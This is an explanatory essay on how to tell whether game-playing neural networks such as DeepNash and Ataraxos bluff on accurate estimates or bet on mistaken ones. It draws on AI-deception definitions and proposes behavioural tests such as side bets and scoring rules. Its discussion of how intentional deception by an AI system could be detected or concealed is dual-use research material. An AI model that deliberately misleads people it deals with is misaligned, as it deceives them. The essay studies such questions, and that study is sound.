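# Telling a learned policy's bluffs from its beliefs when it has no explicit belief module

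## What do "bluff" and "belief" mean for a network trained only on reward?

In a hidden-information game, each player knows something the others do not, such as their own cards in poker or the ranks of their pieces in the board game Stratego. Good players of these games bluff, whether they are humans or programs. Many of these programs are neural networks that learned only from wins and losses against copies of themselves, and their designers gave them no component for representing what an opponent holds. When such a network bets heavily on a weak hand, the bet may rest on an accurate internal estimate that the hand is weak and the opponent is likely to fold, on an estimate that overrates the hand, or on no estimate at all. Telling these cases apart requires experiments on the network's behaviour, inspection of its internals, and a decision about what counts as a belief.

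DeepNash, a Stratego program that DeepMind published in 2022, is a useful first example. In Stratego, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other side's Flag. Players see where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, the players reveal both, and the higher number usually captures the lower. The strongest piece is the 10, and a Scout is only a 2. The Spy is weaker still, but it captures the 10 if it attacks first.

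*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes several moments from DeepNash's matches against people on the games site Gravon, where it won 42 of 50 ranked games. In one, DeepNash chased an 8 with an unrevealed Scout, as a player might do with the 10. The opponent apparently took the Scout for the 10, lured it next to a waiting Spy, attacked, and lost the Spy. Perolat and colleagues call this a positive bluff. In a negative bluff, a high piece passes for a lower one. DeepNash advanced its unrevealed 10, and the opponent assumed it was a lower piece being used to bluff, attacked it with an 8, and lost the 8. In another match, DeepNash brought a Scout up to the opponent's 10 as if it were the Spy, which let a DeepNash 7 capture a 5 a few moves later.

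*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, as quoted in *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009), gives two motives for bluffing: to give a false impression of strength when weak, and to give a false impression of weakness when strong. But von Neumann and Morgenstern were writing about players with desires. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer might naturally interpret it. That is reasonable in a paper about playing strength, but it leaves open what a more literal description would be.

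### What DeepNash contains

DeepNash is at its core a policy, a function that maps a player's observations to a probability for each available action. Its training was model-free, meaning that the network learned only from played games and their results, without a model of the game to plan with. Training was also end-to-end, so a single process ran from raw observation to action, and the network never had to output an estimate of the enemy pieces along the way. Perolat and colleagues state that they built no explicit opponent model to track the likelihood of the opponent's hidden state, and that the agent doesn't use search, which means playing out possible continuations before choosing a move.

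DeepNash's network has four outputs. Three give probabilities over actions for the different stages of placing and moving pieces, and the fourth, the value head, predicts the result of the game from the current position. In one match the value head put DeepNash's chance of winning at around 70% although it had lost a 7 and an 8, apparently because the opponent's 10, 9, an 8 and two 7s were already exposed while DeepNash's own pieces were not. So the network's outputs respond to what each player knows about the other's pieces, but none of them lists the ranks an enemy piece might have.

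DeepNash's input includes the last 40 moves and, for every enemy piece, the probability of each type that the piece could still be. Perolat and colleagues compute these probabilities by counting. For example, before any piece has been revealed, an enemy piece that has moved one square cannot be a Bomb or the Flag. That leaves 33 candidates, including eight Scouts and one 10, so the input gives 8/33 for Scout and 1/33 for the 10. A prediction that spreads probability evenly over the remaining candidates is a card-counting baseline. DeepNash also receives the same table for its own pieces, as the opponent would compute it. So when DeepNash chased that 8, its input already contained both the fact that the chaser was a Scout and a rough version of what the opponent could infer about it. Finding either inside the network would not show that the network had learned to infer it.

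The table depends only on which moves are legal, so it leaves out everything that follows from how people play. Players chase an 8 more readily with some pieces than with others, so a chase is evidence about the chasing piece, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose, using invented figures and ignoring the other ranks, that a player with the 10 would chase in 60% of such positions and a player with a Scout in 5%. Counting pieces alone makes the odds eight to one in favour of a Scout. The chase is twelve times likelier from the 10, so the odds become twelve to eight in favour of the 10, a probability of 60%. If Scouts chase in 10% of positions instead, the probability of the 10 drops to about 43%. The resulting distribution is called the posterior, meaning the probabilities over hidden facts that Bayes' rule gives from the observed history and the other players' strategies.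 Because it depends on those strategies, there is no correct posterior for "a piece that chases an 8" without specifying who is playing.

DeepNash used two additions during play. The team added a memory heuristic because 40 moves of history were sometimes too few. It was a handful of rules such as "a Spy would attack a known 10". If a piece could have attacked a known 10 but made another move, the program ruled out that it was a Spy. Perolat and colleagues observe that the rules worked mostly through the table of what the opponent could infer about DeepNash's own pieces, and helped it avoid some kinds of inconsistent bluffing. These rules were the system's only hand-written reasoning about the opponent's view. A separate filter looked two steps ahead to remove obvious blunders, and it affected under 1.5% of turns on Gravon. Neither addition significantly raised DeepNash's win rate against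 a copy without them.

### Programs that do have a belief module

Other designers have built the program around the posterior, or something close to it. An explicit belief module is a component built to hold or output a probability distribution over hidden facts. ReBeL, a program that beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, is a clear example. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a simplified game in which each player receives one card from a deck of 52. The players cannot see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each of the 52 cards, and the referee acts for them according to the card they really have. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each player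 holds each card. The state of the game becomes a public list of 104 probabilities, 52 per player, and ReBeL's networks take lists of this kind as input.

With ReBeL, anyone checking whether a raise was a bluff can look up the distribution the program was using when it raised. That distribution can still be wrong, because it assumes that the players know each other's policies, and human opponents don't announce theirs, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. But people would know to look for the error in the distribution.

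The method needs more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, and Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) found an approach that needs less computation for Ataraxos, the Stratego program that has since overtaken DeepNash. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. One of its networks chooses moves and learned from self-play. The team then trained a separate belief network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, using games between copies of the finished player and supplying the true answers. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from the belief network, simulates play from them, and adjusts its choice.

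Ataraxos's belief network makes explicit the beliefs its search uses, but leaves the move network as opaque as DeepNash. The belief network affects play only through the search, and Ataraxos can play without either. On the Elo scale of playing strength, the move network alone scored 2095. Adding search raised that to 2218 with the learned belief network and to 2148 with a crude belief suited to an opponent who moves at random, though the uncertainty ranges of the two search scores slightly overlap. In Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side that calls for more bluffing, the move network played its first matches while the belief network was still in training. It bluffed without search or a belief network, and won 50-game series against three of the world's four top-ranked players, including one against Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21.

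The same goes for AlphaHoldem, a 2022 poker program by Zhao, Yan and colleagues. It encodes the visible cards and the betting history as two blocks of numbers, passes them once through a network, and outputs an action in about three milliseconds. According to their paper, *AlphaHoldem*, the game's reward alone drives the learning. They include the full betting history "to aid reasoning with hidden information", but no part of the network is dedicated to that reasoning, and no part of the training checks whether it happens. AlphaHoldem still beat DeepStack, an earlier program that tracks the hands each player might hold.

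People will probably build more programs of this type. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods over more than 7,000 runs. Algorithms derived from game theory did not outperform generic policy-gradient training, which makes an action more likely when it has led to reward. Generic training is often good enough for someone who only wants a strong player, and it produces a network with no labelled beliefs.

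### Two senses of "bluff"

People who build these systems freely describe them in mental terms. Noam Brown, one of the designers of the poker program Pluribus, said in Popular Science's 2019 article *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that "the AI knows" opponents would fold if it bet only on good hands. Gabriele Farina, of the Ataraxos team, told MIT News in 2026 that machines are now "far better at bluffing than humans". But "bluff" has two senses, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

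In the behavioural sense, a bluff is a bet or move with a weak holding that pays only if the opponent responds as if the holding were strong. The chase with the Scout qualifies. One can establish this from the cards, the bets and the payoffs, and the bettor's internal state does not come into it. In the mental sense, a bluff is the same move made by an agent that represents its holding as weak and the opponent as likely to be misled. (DeepNash's negative bluff, with a strong piece passing as a weak one, raises the same questions in mirror image.)

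*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) first describes bluffing as a player "intentionally misrepresenting the strength of their hand", but then identifies bluffs by behaviour. It counts any raise made without a pair and with a card lower than a 10 as an attempted bluff. Its stricter test asks whether the hand is weaker than an observer would expect from the raise, and whether raising pays better than a passive action. Both tests are sensible ways to find bluffs in the behavioural sense, but neither checks for intention. The simpler test would count a raise on an unpaired 6 as an attempted bluff even if the player raised because they had misread the card as a 9.

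*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) is similarly loose in describing the bluffing of Solly, a recent model-free program for Liar's Poker, a game in which players bid on how many times a digit occurs across everyone's hands. Solly uses DeepNash's training algorithm with a much smaller network. The paper reports that Solly used the rebid, a second bid after everyone has challenged the first, to bluff more than humans did. Solly rebid in roughly 33% of three-player hands, against about 8% for each human. But the paper also describes the rebid as particularly valuable to a player with a strong hand, so the 33% figure alone does not give a rate of bluffing in either sense.

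A program can also bluff in one sense but not the other when its workings are entirely open. *Bayesian Poker* (2013) defines bluffing as intentional misrepresentation, and the program it describes bluffs outright in the last round of betting with a probability of 5%. Its programmers wanted to keep opponents uncertain, and the program does this with a random draw. If anyone in this arrangement intends to misrepresent, it seems to be the people who chose the 5%.

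Papers on AI deception tend to choose one sense of the term and state it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effect on the receiver, "regardless of mental-state analogues", and an earlier survey, *AI Deception* (2023), also does not require that the system have a goal of producing false beliefs. This is a sound choice if the aim is to protect the receiver. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives a stricter definition: the deceiver must intentionally cause the other agent's decision, the other agent must have a false belief about some proposition, and the deceiver must not believe that proposition. An agent that bets big because it mistakenly believes it has the best hand may leave its opponent with the same false belief, but it fails the last condition because it holds that belief itself.

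### Three explanations of one bet

Applying a condition like that to a network requires a neutral term for whatever the network has in place of beliefs. Here, "estimate" means any internal state that carries information about a hidden fact. Philosophers dispute whether an estimate must also play some role in choosing actions to count as a belief. The estimate that causes the chosen action, if any does, is the operative estimate. It is distorted if it departs systematically from the posterior.

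An agent deciding whether to bet can be right or wrong about how its holding compares with the opponent's, what exactly the opponent holds, and how the opponent will respond. It can be right about one and not another. For example, it could estimate its chance of winning well without having a view about which cards the opponent holds, or identify those cards correctly but misjudge how the opponent will respond to a bet. Which errors are possible also depends on the game. In poker, an agent can be wrong about all three. In DeepNash's chase, if the 8 was already face up, both ranks were in the network's input, and the network could misjudge only what the opponent would do.

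Suppose, then, that a network with a hopeless hand makes a large bet. There are three rival explanations:

- The bet is a bluff on an accurate estimate. Somewhere in the network is the information that the hand is weak and that the opponent will probably fold, and this information produces the bet.
- The bet is an honest bet on a distorted estimate. The network overrates its hand, perhaps because it underrates the opponent's, and it bets as it would with a hand that really was strong.
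- The bet is a trained response with no estimate behind it. Bets in situations with certain surface features won chips during training, so the network now bets when those features appear.

Each explanation has some plausibility. An accurate estimate would be useful, and training favours what is useful. Distortion is a natural result of training on unrepresentative games. When Sokota and colleagues replaced Ataraxos's learned starting arrangements with random ones, it played worse, which they attribute partly to the move network's "bad assumptions" about its opponents' pieces. They inferred this from the training games and the results, and they presuppose that the network makes assumptions. As for the trained response, Začiragić and colleagues say their reward-trained agent has no built-in concept of bluffing and bluffs only because training rewarded certain aggressive actions. This is true,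 but it doesn't rule out the other two explanations, because reward is the origin of the behaviour under all three and a concept that nobody built in may still have formed during training.

A little arithmetic shows how an accurate and a distorted estimate can lead to the same bet. Let the pot be 100 chips and the bet 100, with all the cards out and the network last to act. If *f* is the probability that the opponent folds and *q* the probability of winning when the opponent calls, the bet is worth

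100*f* + (1 − *f*)(200*q* − 100(1 − *q*)).

A network that estimates *q* at 0 and *f* at 0.6 values betting at 20 chips and giving up at 0, so it bets. Another network with the same hopeless hand estimates *q* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.2. It values betting at 84 chips and checking at 68 (if it expects to beat the hands that fold), so it also bets. An onlooker would see identical bets on identical hands. Real networks need not contain these numbers.

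The explanations predict different behavior when conditions change. Suppose both networks face an opponent who never folds, and both detect this. The bet is now worth −100 to the bluffing network, which should stop. The network that overrates its hand should keep betting, because it expects to profit from a player who calls with everything. If instead the bet doubles to 200 and the estimated chance of a fold stays the same, the bluff loses 20 chips on average, while the overrated hand appears to gain 100. A trained response may persist through either change or disappear after an irrelevant one, depending on which features trigger it.

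The condition that the networks register the change is hard for programs like these to meet. DeepNash receives the current game and at most 40 past moves, but nothing about an opponent's habits in earlier games. Under any of the three explanations, it would keep chasing 8s with Scouts against someone who had never fallen for the bluff. AlphaHoldem's input records the betting, so it would show a bigger bet, but it would show that an opponent is more stubborn only as far as the stubbornness appears in the current hand.

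## Why is a record of bets not enough to tell a bluff from a mistaken belief?

Often an analyst can't change the conditions of play and has only a record of a network's past hands, with every card visible. A long record shows how often the network bets each holding in each situation, but bluffs and honest mistakes can produce the same frequencies. A poker game with three cards shows how this can happen, and it is small enough to check every number by hand.

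### Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduces poker to two players and three cards, now usually called the Jack, Queen and King, from lowest to highest. Each player puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and draws a card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player either folds and loses the ante, or calls by adding a chip, and the higher card takes the pot. After a check, the second player can also check, in which case the higher card wins the antes, or bet, in which case the first player must fold or call. A player wins or loses two chips if a bet is called, and one chip otherwise.

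Kuhn found every equilibrium of this game, that is, every pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. The first player has a whole family of them, which differ in a single number *a* between 0 and 1/3. The first player bets the Jack with probability *a* and the King with probability 3*a*, and always checks the Queen. The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, whatever the value of *a*. For *a* = 1/6, the probabilities of putting a chip in are:

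| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, opening | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| First player, after checking and facing a bet | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second player, after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player, facing a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Kuhn uses "bluffing" in a purely behavioural sense, to mean betting with the lowest card. That card, the Jack, loses every showdown, so betting with it makes money only when the opponent folds.

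### One bet fits many beliefs

A first player who checks the Jack always loses one chip, either at the showdown or by folding to a bet. A first player who bets it faces a King half the time, and a King always calls, which costs two chips. The other half of the time the opponent has the Queen, calls with probability 1/3 and folds with probability 2/3. The average result is

½(−2) + ½(⅓(−2) + ⅔(1)) = −1.

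So betting and checking are worth the same. Against this opponent, the first player loses one chip on average with the Jack, however often it bets. We therefore can't infer a preference from its choice, or a belief that might lie behind one.

The free choice of *a* depends on the bet being the same size as the ante, but betting and checking the Jack are also worth the same when the bet is smaller. In that case, Kuhn found that the first player has just one optimal strategy. With a bet of half the ante, for example, it is to bet the King always and the Jack exactly a fifth of the time. In any equilibrium, a player who randomises between two actions must expect the same from both, or they would do better to drop the worse one. Bluffing frequencies in equilibrium poker are mostly of this kind, so the decisions where bluffs occur tend to be the ones where the player's choice is least informative.

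Now suppose that the first player's beliefs might be wrong. Let *q* now stand for the probability that the first player, holding the Jack, gives to the opponent having the King. Let *c* be the probability that the first player gives to a Queen calling. If the first player also expects a King to call every time, the bet is worth

−2*q* + (1 − *q*)(−2*c* + (1 − *c*)),

and checking is worth −1. Betting is therefore at least as good as checking when

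*c* ≤ (2 − 3*q*) / (3(1 − *q*)).

The correct value of *q* is 0.5, because the opponent hasn't acted yet and is equally likely to hold either of two cards. At that value the break-even *c* is 0.333, which is the Queen's true calling rate. But a player who thinks the opponent holds the King with probability 0.4 also breaks even if it expects the Queen to call with probability 0.444. For a player who thinks the King's probability is 0.6, the break-even calling rate is 0.167. The first player underestimates the chance of facing the King and overestimates how often the Queen calls, and the second makes the opposite errors. Both could bet the Jack a sixth of the time, exactly like a player with accurate beliefs.

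These players all estimate the same chance of a fold. The opponent folds only when they hold a Queen and don't call, so the chance of a fold is (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*), which is 1/3 in all three cases. A player could even estimate that number from experience without having any view about which card the opponent holds.

The record of bets rules out some beliefs but leaves a wide range possible. A player who cares only about chips and regularly bets the Jack can't believe the opponent holds the King with probability above 2/3, because the bet would then lose chips on average even if the opponent always folded the Queen.

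### An honest player with the same record

All the players so far knew that they held the Jack. A player who overrates its own hand can produce the same record of bets, and this case matters more for networks.

In the strategy with *a* = 1/3, the first player bets every King and bluffs with a third of the Jacks. Another player might never bluff, but mistake a Jack for a King at random one time in three. If it bets whenever it thinks it has the King, it also bets every King and a third of its Jacks, but its bets on Jacks are mistakes. When it recognises the Jack, it checks and then folds to a bet, as the bluffer does after checking a Jack. If the two also play the Queen alike, their records match at every decision, however many hands the analyst collects.

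With *a* = 1/6, the mistaken player's record no longer matches a bluffer's. The mistaken player should now bet only half of the hands it takes for Kings and check the rest. If it checks and its opponent bets, it will call with any hand it takes for a King, which is occasionally a Jack. Against the second player in the table above, this happens with about one Jack in twelve. A player who recognises the Jack never makes that call. So a record can reveal a distorted estimate when the distortion also affects a decision at which accurate players all do the same thing, but the game may not contain such a decision.

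Random misreading would be an odd fault in a network, because a network computes the same probabilities each time it receives the same input. In full-size poker, a network could instead consistently overrate one in every three kinds of weak hand and bet on those every time. An analyst who separated the kinds would see that the network always bets some weak hands and never bets others. But a competent bluffer may also choose particular weak hands to bluff with, so this pattern doesn't show whether the network is bluffing or mistaken either.

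### The same record with no belief at all

A program could play the game using only the table for *a* = 1/6. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) counts twelve situations that the players can distinguish, six per player, and the table has one number for each situation. The program would look up the number for its card and the betting so far, then compare it with a random number to decide whether to put in a chip. It would bluff with the Jack a sixth of the time, but it would contain no estimate of the opponent's card or of how the opponent will respond.

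A program can bet at the right frequencies without understanding its opponent's position. This one bets exactly three times as often with a King as with a Jack, which makes calling and folding equally good for a second player holding a Queen. Kuhn understood the second player's position when he worked out that ratio, but the program needs only the result. Training could likewise adjust a network's betting frequencies until they have the right ratio, without the network representing why it is right.

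A table like this isn't a realistic account of a large program such as DeepNash. According to Perolat and colleagues, methods that store action probabilities for every distinguishable situation have, with compression, handled games with up to 10¹⁴ of them, and Stratego is more than a hundred orders of magnitude too big. DeepNash must therefore respond to features that many positions share. These might include an estimate of the enemy's pieces, or only cues such as "an unrevealed piece is next to an exposed 8". A trained network may therefore have beliefs, but the table shows that bluffing at the right frequency doesn't prove it.

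### What the second player should believe

The second player has evidence to work with, because the first player has already acted. Suppose the second player holds the Queen and the first player uses *a* = 1/6. Before any action, the first player is equally likely to hold the King or the Jack, so the probability of a King is 0.5. A King bets half the time and a Jack a sixth of the time, so after a bet Bayes' rule gives

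(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 0.75.

After a check, the probabilities to compare are 1/2 for the King and 5/6 for the Jack, which gives

(1/2) / (1/2 + 5/6) = 0.375.

Garrido-Merchán works through an example in which the first player never bets the Jack or the Queen and bets the King a third of the time. A second player holding the Queen should believe that the first player has the King with probability 0.4 after a check and 1 after a bet. These probabilities are correct only for this opponent.

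After the first player checks, the second player's action with the Queen doesn't reveal the posterior. Suppose the first player has a Jack with probability 0.625 and a King with probability 0.375. If the second player bets, the first player folds a Jack and calls with a King, so the bet is worth 0.625 × 1 − 0.375 × 2, or −0.125 chips. Checking is worth 0.625 − 0.375, or 0.25 chips. Other probabilities give different values, but checking is better whenever the chance of a King is above zero. A network could therefore play this position perfectly while its estimate of that chance stayed at 0.5, or at almost any other number.

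A player's choice when it holds a Queen and faces a bet reveals more about its beliefs. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against a Jack and loses two against a King, so calling and folding are equally good on average when the chance of a King is 0.75. A player maximising its chips would always call if it put that chance lower and always fold if it put it higher. If we know that a player has this goal and it sometimes calls and sometimes folds, its estimate must be 0.75. This inference works because no further decision follows the call, so the opponent's card is the only thing in doubt.

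### Measuring belief by betting

Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), considered the lowest odds at which people would bet on something a fundamentally sound measure of how strongly they believe it. But he called the method inexact, partly because an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because some people like or dislike betting for its own sake. He therefore tried to measure a person's values and beliefs together from their choices. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms chooses as if by a single probability distribution and a single scale of value, or utility.

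Savage's distribution is unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same value in every state of the world. Health insurance is a standard counterexample, because money may be worth more or less to people when they are ill. If utilities can vary with the state, the same choices fit many different probabilities, a problem Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990).

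In Kuhn poker, one first player with a Jack might believe the opponent has the King with probability 0.5 and value all chips equally. Another might put that probability at 0.6, but value chips at 5/6 of their normal worth when the opponent has the King and at 5/4 when the opponent has the Queen. Since 0.6 × 5/6 and 0.4 × 5/4 both equal 0.5, the two players assign the same expected value to every bet they could make with this hand. This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the earlier trade-off between *q* and *c*. New stakes or side bets might resolve that trade-off, but these two players would value those bets the same too, as long as the payoffs were in chips.

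Strange interpretations, such as the second player's values, are hard to exclude on principle, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and errors. They assume an observer who already knows the complete policy and how the environment works, so further observation cannot help. Every reward function still fits the policy when paired with a suitable planner, because one possible planner outputs that policy whatever the reward.

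Their paper lists three extreme pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy. In the first, the agent wants nothing and its planner ignores rewards. In Kuhn poker, that planner would be the lookup table. In the second, the agent wants only to take the actions it does take. In the third, the agent wants to avoid those actions, but its planner always picks the worst action available.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account does not rule these pairs out. If simplicity means the length of the shortest program, the extreme pairs are among the simplest of all, because any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the extreme pairs contain hardly anything else. Reversing both the goal and the planner of a sensible account also adds almost nothing to its length, so the reversed account is almost as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann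 conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent that observation cannot supply. Their argument depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, as they acknowledge, and it applies to observers who see only behaviour, whereas researchers who study a network can also examine its internals.

### Does it help to know the reward?

An analyst could reply that people's values are private, but the designers of a poker network wrote its reward. A chip counts as one chip whichever card the opponent holds, which rules out a player who values chips differently depending on that card. On this argument, we should be able to infer the network's beliefs from its bets.

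This is a good reply to the problem of state-dependent utility, but it doesn't settle whether a bet was a bluff or a mistaken belief. In Armstrong and Mindermann's scheme, fixing the reward still leaves the planner undetermined, and the planner would contain any mistaken beliefs. The lookup table fits the known reward as well as an accurate bluffer does. The trade-off between *q* and *c* also remains, since it arose among players who all valued chips in the ordinary way.

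The reward is also seldom the only thing that training optimises. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) describes a typical case. Big 2 is a card game in which players race to get rid of their cards, and the researchers trained networks for it with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. In their first run the policy became steadily less random. They suspected that this made it too predictable, and added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

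*L* = *L*(policy) + *c*ᵥ *L*(value) − *β* E[*H*(π(· | *o*))].

The first part favours actions that led to reward, and the second improves the network's prediction of the result. *H* is entropy, which measures how evenly the policy π spreads its probability over the available actions after an observation *o*. Because of the minus sign, training favours randomness, and *β* sets the strength of this effect. Networks with a larger *β* stayed more random throughout training, and a moderate *β* improved play.

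The researchers had a strategic reason for adding the term, but the term itself applies to every decision alike, whether or not there is anything to hide. For a single choice between betting and checking, the policy that maximises average reward plus *β* times entropy bets with probability

1 / (1 + e^((*v*(check) − *v*(bet)) / *β*)),

where *v* is the expected number of chips. Suppose the second player calls with the Queen 40% of the time instead of a third. Betting the Jack is now worth −1.1 chips, so a player who cared only about chips would never do it. With *β* at 0.05, the formula gives a bet 12% of the time, and with *β* at 0.2 it gives 38%. The 12% lies inside the equilibrium range for the Jack, so in a record it would look like skilful bluffing, though every such bet loses money compared with checking.

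Economists use the same formula to describe people who make mistakes, and who make them more often when those mistakes lose them less. Garrido-Merchán points out that this model, known as quantal response, is mathematically the same as entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. A designer can't easily leave out entropy regularisation. Rudolph and colleagues explain that policy-gradient learners that play against themselves without it generally cycle or behave chaotically instead of settling on an equilibrium. They also note that magnetic mirror descent, one of the methods that does well in hidden-information games, uses more entropy regularisation than is usual in single-player problems.

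DeepNash's training altered the reward by penalising the network for giving an action a higher probability than a reference policy did. The newly trained policy periodically replaced the reference. In theory, the first reference's influence fades and the successive policies approach an equilibrium of the original game. But Perolat and colleagues show that this can take several rounds of training. In their example, the players of a simple game choose heads or tails and start from a reference that picks heads 99.9% of the time. After the first round, one player still picks heads 89.6% of the time.

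Randomness also came from the way DeepNash turns its outputs into probabilities, which gives every legal action some chance of being selected. Perolat and colleagues call the results "low-probability mistakes", and observe that a patient opponent could make neutral moves until DeepNash made one. They therefore trained the network further with a rule that removes actions with probabilities below 3% and rounds the remaining probabilities to multiples of 1/32. A strange move that survives this filter is less likely to be an accident, but an action with a probability of 10% survives whether or not there is a reason for it.

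An analyst who knows *β* can try to correct for it. In the example with the Jack, a betting rate of 12% at *β* = 0.05 implies that a bet is worth about 0.1 chips less than a check, so the chance of a fold is about 0.3. This assumes that training reached the exact optimum, which is doubtful for a large network. Even if it did, a 0.3 chance of a fold fits a player who believes the opponent has the King with probability 0.5 and would call with the Queen with probability 0.4. It fits equally well if those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.25.

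## Which behavioural tests separate a bluff from a mistaken belief?

Experimenters can learn more by changing the rules or payoffs than by studying a record of past hands. A bluff makes money when the opponent folds, while an honest bet makes money mainly when the opponent calls and loses. Experimenters can remove one of these sources of profit and see whether the network still bets, or offer it a new payoff that depends only on the hidden cards.

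### Final calls

To test whether a network that bets weak hands is bluffing or mistakenly believes they are strong, experimenters can deal it the same hands in a position where it has to answer a bet. A call that ends the betting can't be a bluff, because it can't make anyone fold. Whether the call is profitable depends on its price and the chance of having the better hand. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player with a Queen should call a bet when the chance that the opponent has a King is at most 0.75.

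Of the two players with identical records, one bluffs with a third of its Jacks and the other mistakes a third of its Jacks for Kings. Experimenters can tell them apart by moving both to the second seat and having the first player bet. The bluffer folds every Jack, while the mistaken player calls with a third of them and loses two chips each time. This difference doesn't show in the first seat because the mistaken player bets whenever it thinks it has a King, so it never has to decide whether to call with one. The lookup table also folds every Jack, so this test doesn't distinguish it from the bluffer.

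A correct fold to an opponent's bet doesn't prove that the network's own bets with the same hand were bluffs. The opponent's bet is evidence that the opponent's hand is strong, so the network might overrate a weak hand when it acts first but judge it correctly after the opponent bets.

A single call also gives only a rough figure, because it puts the estimate on one side of 0.75. Experimenters can narrow the range by having the house add *d* chips to a successful caller's winnings. If *p* is the chance of a King, a player with a Queen should then call when

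(1 − *p*)(2 + *d*) − 2*p* ≥ −1, that is, when *p* ≤ (3 + *d*)/(4 + *d*).

The limit is 0.8 with a bonus of one chip and about 0.67 with a fee of one chip. The network's estimate is the limit at which it switches from calling to folding. The house has to set the bonus or fee because players choose their bet sizes partly based on their cards, so a bigger bet from the opponent would change both the price of calling and the network's estimate.

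In Stratego, the nearest equivalent of a final call is an attack on a hidden piece. The attack reveals both pieces, so the attacker can't win the exchange by bluffing. But the game continues, and a player may sacrifice a low-value piece just to learn what the other one is. An attack is therefore weaker evidence of what the player expected to find than a final call is.

### Games without folding

In Kuhn poker, a tester can create an opponent who never folds by requiring the second player to call every bet. Betting the Jack then always loses two chips, while checking lets the player limit the loss to one. A bluffer who estimates their hand accurately should therefore stop betting the Jack, but a player who mistakes it for a King should keep betting.

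A trained response that depends only on the card and the betting so far would also make the network keep betting. So if the network stops, that is good evidence that its bet relied on the opponent folding. If it continues, it may be overrating its hand or merely repeating a trained response. The final-call test can then help, since a player that overrates its hand should also call with it.

The no-fold test works best on the last betting round. Earlier in a hand of Texas hold'em, players often bet with weak cards that could still improve. These bets make money partly from folds and partly from the chance of improving, so in the test a player with accurate estimates might stop making some of them and keep making others.

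### Side bets on the hidden card

Experimenters can also offer the network a side bet on the hidden card that wins *w* chips if the opponent doesn't have the King and loses *l* chips if they do. The network should accept when the chance of a King is at most *w*/(*w* + *l*). Suppose the network plays second and holds a Queen, and the first player bets with half of their Kings and bluffs with a sixth of their Jacks. The chance of a King is then 0.375 after a check and 0.75 after a bet, so at even money the network should accept the side bet after a check and refuse it after a bet.

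The answer after a check is especially useful because experimenters can learn almost nothing from the player's own move there. They can vary the odds to measure the estimate more closely. An accurate player breaks even on a side bet that wins three chips or loses five after a check, and on one that wins three chips or loses one after a bet.

Side bets also distinguish the first players who bluff equally often with the Jack but for different reasons. A player who thinks the opponent has a 0.4 chance of holding the King should accept an even-money bet that the opponent doesn't hold it, and a player who thinks the chance is 0.6 should refuse. A side bet on winning a showdown would expose a player who misreads the Jack, because a player who knows it has the lowest card should refuse that bet at any odds.

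The opponent mustn't learn about the side bet, or they might play differently. The network also needs a way to receive and answer the offer. A lookup table for Kuhn poker has no entry for the offer, so the trained-response explanation predicts no sensible pattern of answers.

### Paying for a stated probability

Instead of offering many bets, experimenters can ask for a probability and pay according to its accuracy. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's real estimate gives the highest average payment. One common rule pays

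1 − (1 − *r*)² if the opponent has the King, and 1 − *r*² if not,

where *r* is the reported chance of a King. A player whose real estimate is *p* expects to lose (*r* − *p*)² by reporting *r* instead, so the best report is *p*. But small errors cost little. After a check, a player with a Queen who reports 0.5 instead of 0.375 loses only about 1.6% of the maximum payment, so a network trained on this reward would have a weak incentive to correct the last part of an error.

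Players may also hedge, using the report as insurance. Someone who calls with the Queen loses the hand if the opponent has the King, and overstating the chance of a King earns them more from the scoring rule in that case. A network that maximises its average number of chips has no reason to hedge, but one rewarded for winning a whole match might, because a chip can matter more in some positions than in others.

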